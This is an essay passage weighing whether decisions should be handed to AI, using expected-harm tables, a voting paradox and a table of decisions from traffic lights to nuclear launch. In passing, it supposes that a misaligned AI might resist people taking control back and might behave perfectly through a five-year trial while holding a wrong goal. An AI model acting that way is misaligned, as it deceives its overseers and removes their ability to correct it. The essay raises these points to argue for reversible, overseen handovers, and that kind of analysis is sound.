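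His earlier remarks mostly fit this distinction between doing a task and governing. In February he told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but those cases could all be tasks, like surgery. He has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, which sounds much more like governing. But he presented this as only one possibility, and said the AIs' judgements could derive from human values.

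Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record. The closest thing to contrary evidence Mowshowitz found was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which Amodei may never have approved. Outsiders can't determine what Amodei privately believes, and the argument for handover could be sound or unsound whatever he believes.

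### From doing a task to governing

An AI's error rate at one task is weak evidence of how well it would do a very different one. Driverless cars make the same kinds of decision millions of times, and everyone can see the crashes. A government may decide only once whether to enter a particular war, and nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

Supporters of a handover could reply that a superintelligence would have a good record at thousands of tasks, including much of what governments do, such as forecasting and drafting laws. They could add that voters choose new leaders on far less evidence.

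But giving an AI authority also changes what it can do. Commenters on MIRI's essay disagreed about how much this matters. Crash tests are good evidence about a car because the cars people buy are almost exact copies of the ones tested. Satellites are harder to test because engineers can put every part in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity. One commenter imagined two dozen things changing once an AI is powerful enough for its failure to be fatal. Developers might have observed 12 of them in weaker systems and foreseen another six, leaving six surprises. If each surprise independently had a 10% chance of causing disaster, the overall chance of disaster would be 47%.

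Another commenter objected that a new setting alone is no reason to expect failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But the commenter also thought it foolish to assume that an AI would behave well with the means to seize power just because it had behaved well without them. Excellent work under supervision, even across many tasks, doesn't settle whether an AI would behave well once it could seize power.

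### Who decides what counts as an error

The first premise assumes that people agree on what "better" means. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. One would save 100 people aged about 80, who would each live another five years. The other would save 20 children, who would each live another 60. The first would save more lives, but the second would save more years of life (1,200 compared with 500). Even if an AI forecast these outcomes perfectly, people would still disagree about which programme the service should fund.

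Many political arguments are easier than this because they are largely about facts. Two parties may both want less crime and disagree only about which policy would reduce it, and an AI that forecast well could help a great deal. It might also learn what people value in far more detail than an election reveals.

Knowing everyone's values would not always produce an answer, though. Suppose a town can build a park, a school or a road, and its three residents rank them as follows:

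| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Park | School | Road |
| Resident 2 | School | Road | Park |
| Resident 3 | Road | Park | School |

Two out of three residents prefer a park to a school, two prefer the school to a road, and two prefer the road to the park. Whatever the AI builds, a majority would have preferred something else. Someone has to choose a rule for settling such cases, and different rules favour different residents.

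People could set the standard themselves and leave the AI to meet it. For example, a parliament might decide how much weight to give a year of life and let an AI allocate the health budget accordingly. This works as long as the standard is fairly complete. If the parliament only tells the AI to "improve health", the AI will make most of the political choices.

### Whether people could take the decision back

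Suppose human decisions in some area cause 100 units of harm a year. An AI would cause 20 if it turned out well and 1,000 if it turned out badly, and there is a 90% chance that it would turn out well. The expected harm over 50 years depends heavily on whether people can change their minds:

| Choice | Expected harm over 50 years |
|---|---|
| People keep deciding | 5,000 |
| The AI decides permanently | 5,900 |
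| The AI decides, but people take over again after a year if it turns out badly | 1,490 |

The AI is equally good in the last two rows. A permanent handover is worse than keeping people in charge, but a reversible one is much better than either. Keeping it reversible for 50 years is difficult, since people may lose the skills they would need to take back control, and a misaligned AI might resist.

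Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die while a regulator gathers evidence. In this example, a five-year delay adds 400 units of harm if the AI is good. But if those five years revealed for certain whether the AI was good, total expected harm would be 1,760, less than a third of the expected harm from an immediate permanent handover. Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it, and a capable AI with the wrong goal might behave perfectly for all five years.

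Human rule can also end in ruin. If it carried a 1% risk each year, the risk over 50 years would be about 39%. A permanent handover with a single 10% risk of ruin would then be safer, provided it removed the human risk completely. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, considers it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will give them. The risk of ruin under human rule is the best argument for a handover, but nobody knows how large either risk is. People might also lower the risk from human rule without giving up control, for instance by using AI to check compliance with arms treaties.

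### Whether legitimacy matters when people decide worse

Someone could accept that an AI would make better decisions and still deny that it should make them. An adult patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, because it is the patient's body. Amodei applies similar reasoning to governments. According to Castro, he compared rule by AI to autocracy, and he thinks that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

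People may also value doing something themselves. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a pre-programmed speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never run the game but had a new world record within a couple of days. That is an excellent result for anyone who wants a faster run, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to master the game.

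These reasons are much weaker when other people are harmed. A patient who refuses surgery mostly risks their own life, but a bad driver also risks other people's, so governments take away dangerous drivers' licences. If human government caused a million more deaths than an AI would, it would be hard to justify self-rule to the victims' families.

People can also hand over power legitimately. Many parliaments let independent central banks set interest rates, partly because they expect the banks to do it better, and a country could vote to give an AI a similar role. But a parliament can take back a central bank's powers, while a permanent handover to an AI would bind even the people who voted against it and everyone born later.

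In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if asked. Amodei wants AI to answer to democratic processes, and has warned that people shouldn't trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Lovely thinks a truly democratic approach would be incompatible with what Anthropic is trying to build.

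### Handing over authority without deciding to

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing may be hard to maintain. Suppose an AI drafts all of a ministry's decisions and officials approve them. The officials are still in charge if they read every draft and change one in ten, but if the drafts become so good that they stop reading them, the AI is governing, even though a person signs every decision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more.

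Competition could push people to hand over decisions to AI, because a company that waits for human approval may lose customers to one that doesn't. Ball concedes that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat human-run ones, many basic principles of liberal society may have to go. But he thinks believers in the silent consensus have overestimated the speed of change. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. That is a fair point about speed, but slow change could still lead to the same result.

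Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a good alternative to handing control to superintelligence, because every plan Mowshowitz knows of for keeping humans in charge is either unstable or worse than a handover. The remaining option is not to build superintelligence. Boaz Barak has proposed using AI to monitor other AIs and keeping the trustworthy ones ahead of the rest. Mowshowitz objects that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

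AI companies already face this problem in their own work. Amodei doesn't expect Claude to be able to safely build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", but according to The Straits Times, he has not said where the limit should be. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to require reports on how much of this work companies have automated. Such reports would at least let outsiders see a handover as it happened.

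### Which decisions to hand over

Better performance is a stronger reason to hand over some decisions than others. Much depends on the stakes, on whether people can reverse the handover, and on how well they can measure the results.

| Decision | Worst plausible error | Could people take back control? | Could they tell who decides better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a city's traffic lights | A day of traffic jams | Yes, within hours | Yes, within weeks |
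| Choosing insulin doses in a hospital | A patient's death | Yes, if doctors stay in practice | Yes, with a large enough trial |
| Choosing what a country's schools teach | A badly educated generation | Yes, but only over years | Barely, because results take decades and people want different things |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Ruin | Not after a launch | No, because there are almost no past cases |

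For traffic lights, better average performance is reason enough to let the AI decide. Insulin dosing has higher stakes, so a hospital would also need evidence about severe errors, and could limit the dose the AI can give. For schools, the main difficulty is measuring performance. An AI could suggest lessons for some schools to try, while elected officials continued to decide the goals of education.

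No test could show that an AI was safe enough to order a nuclear launch. But it might be better than a tired officer at recognising a false alarm, so a government could let it block a launch but never order one. An enemy who learned how to make the AI block a launch could then attack without fear of retaliation. Before relying on the AI, the government would have to pay people to look for such a trick as hard as researchers looked for ways to beat the Go program KataGo.
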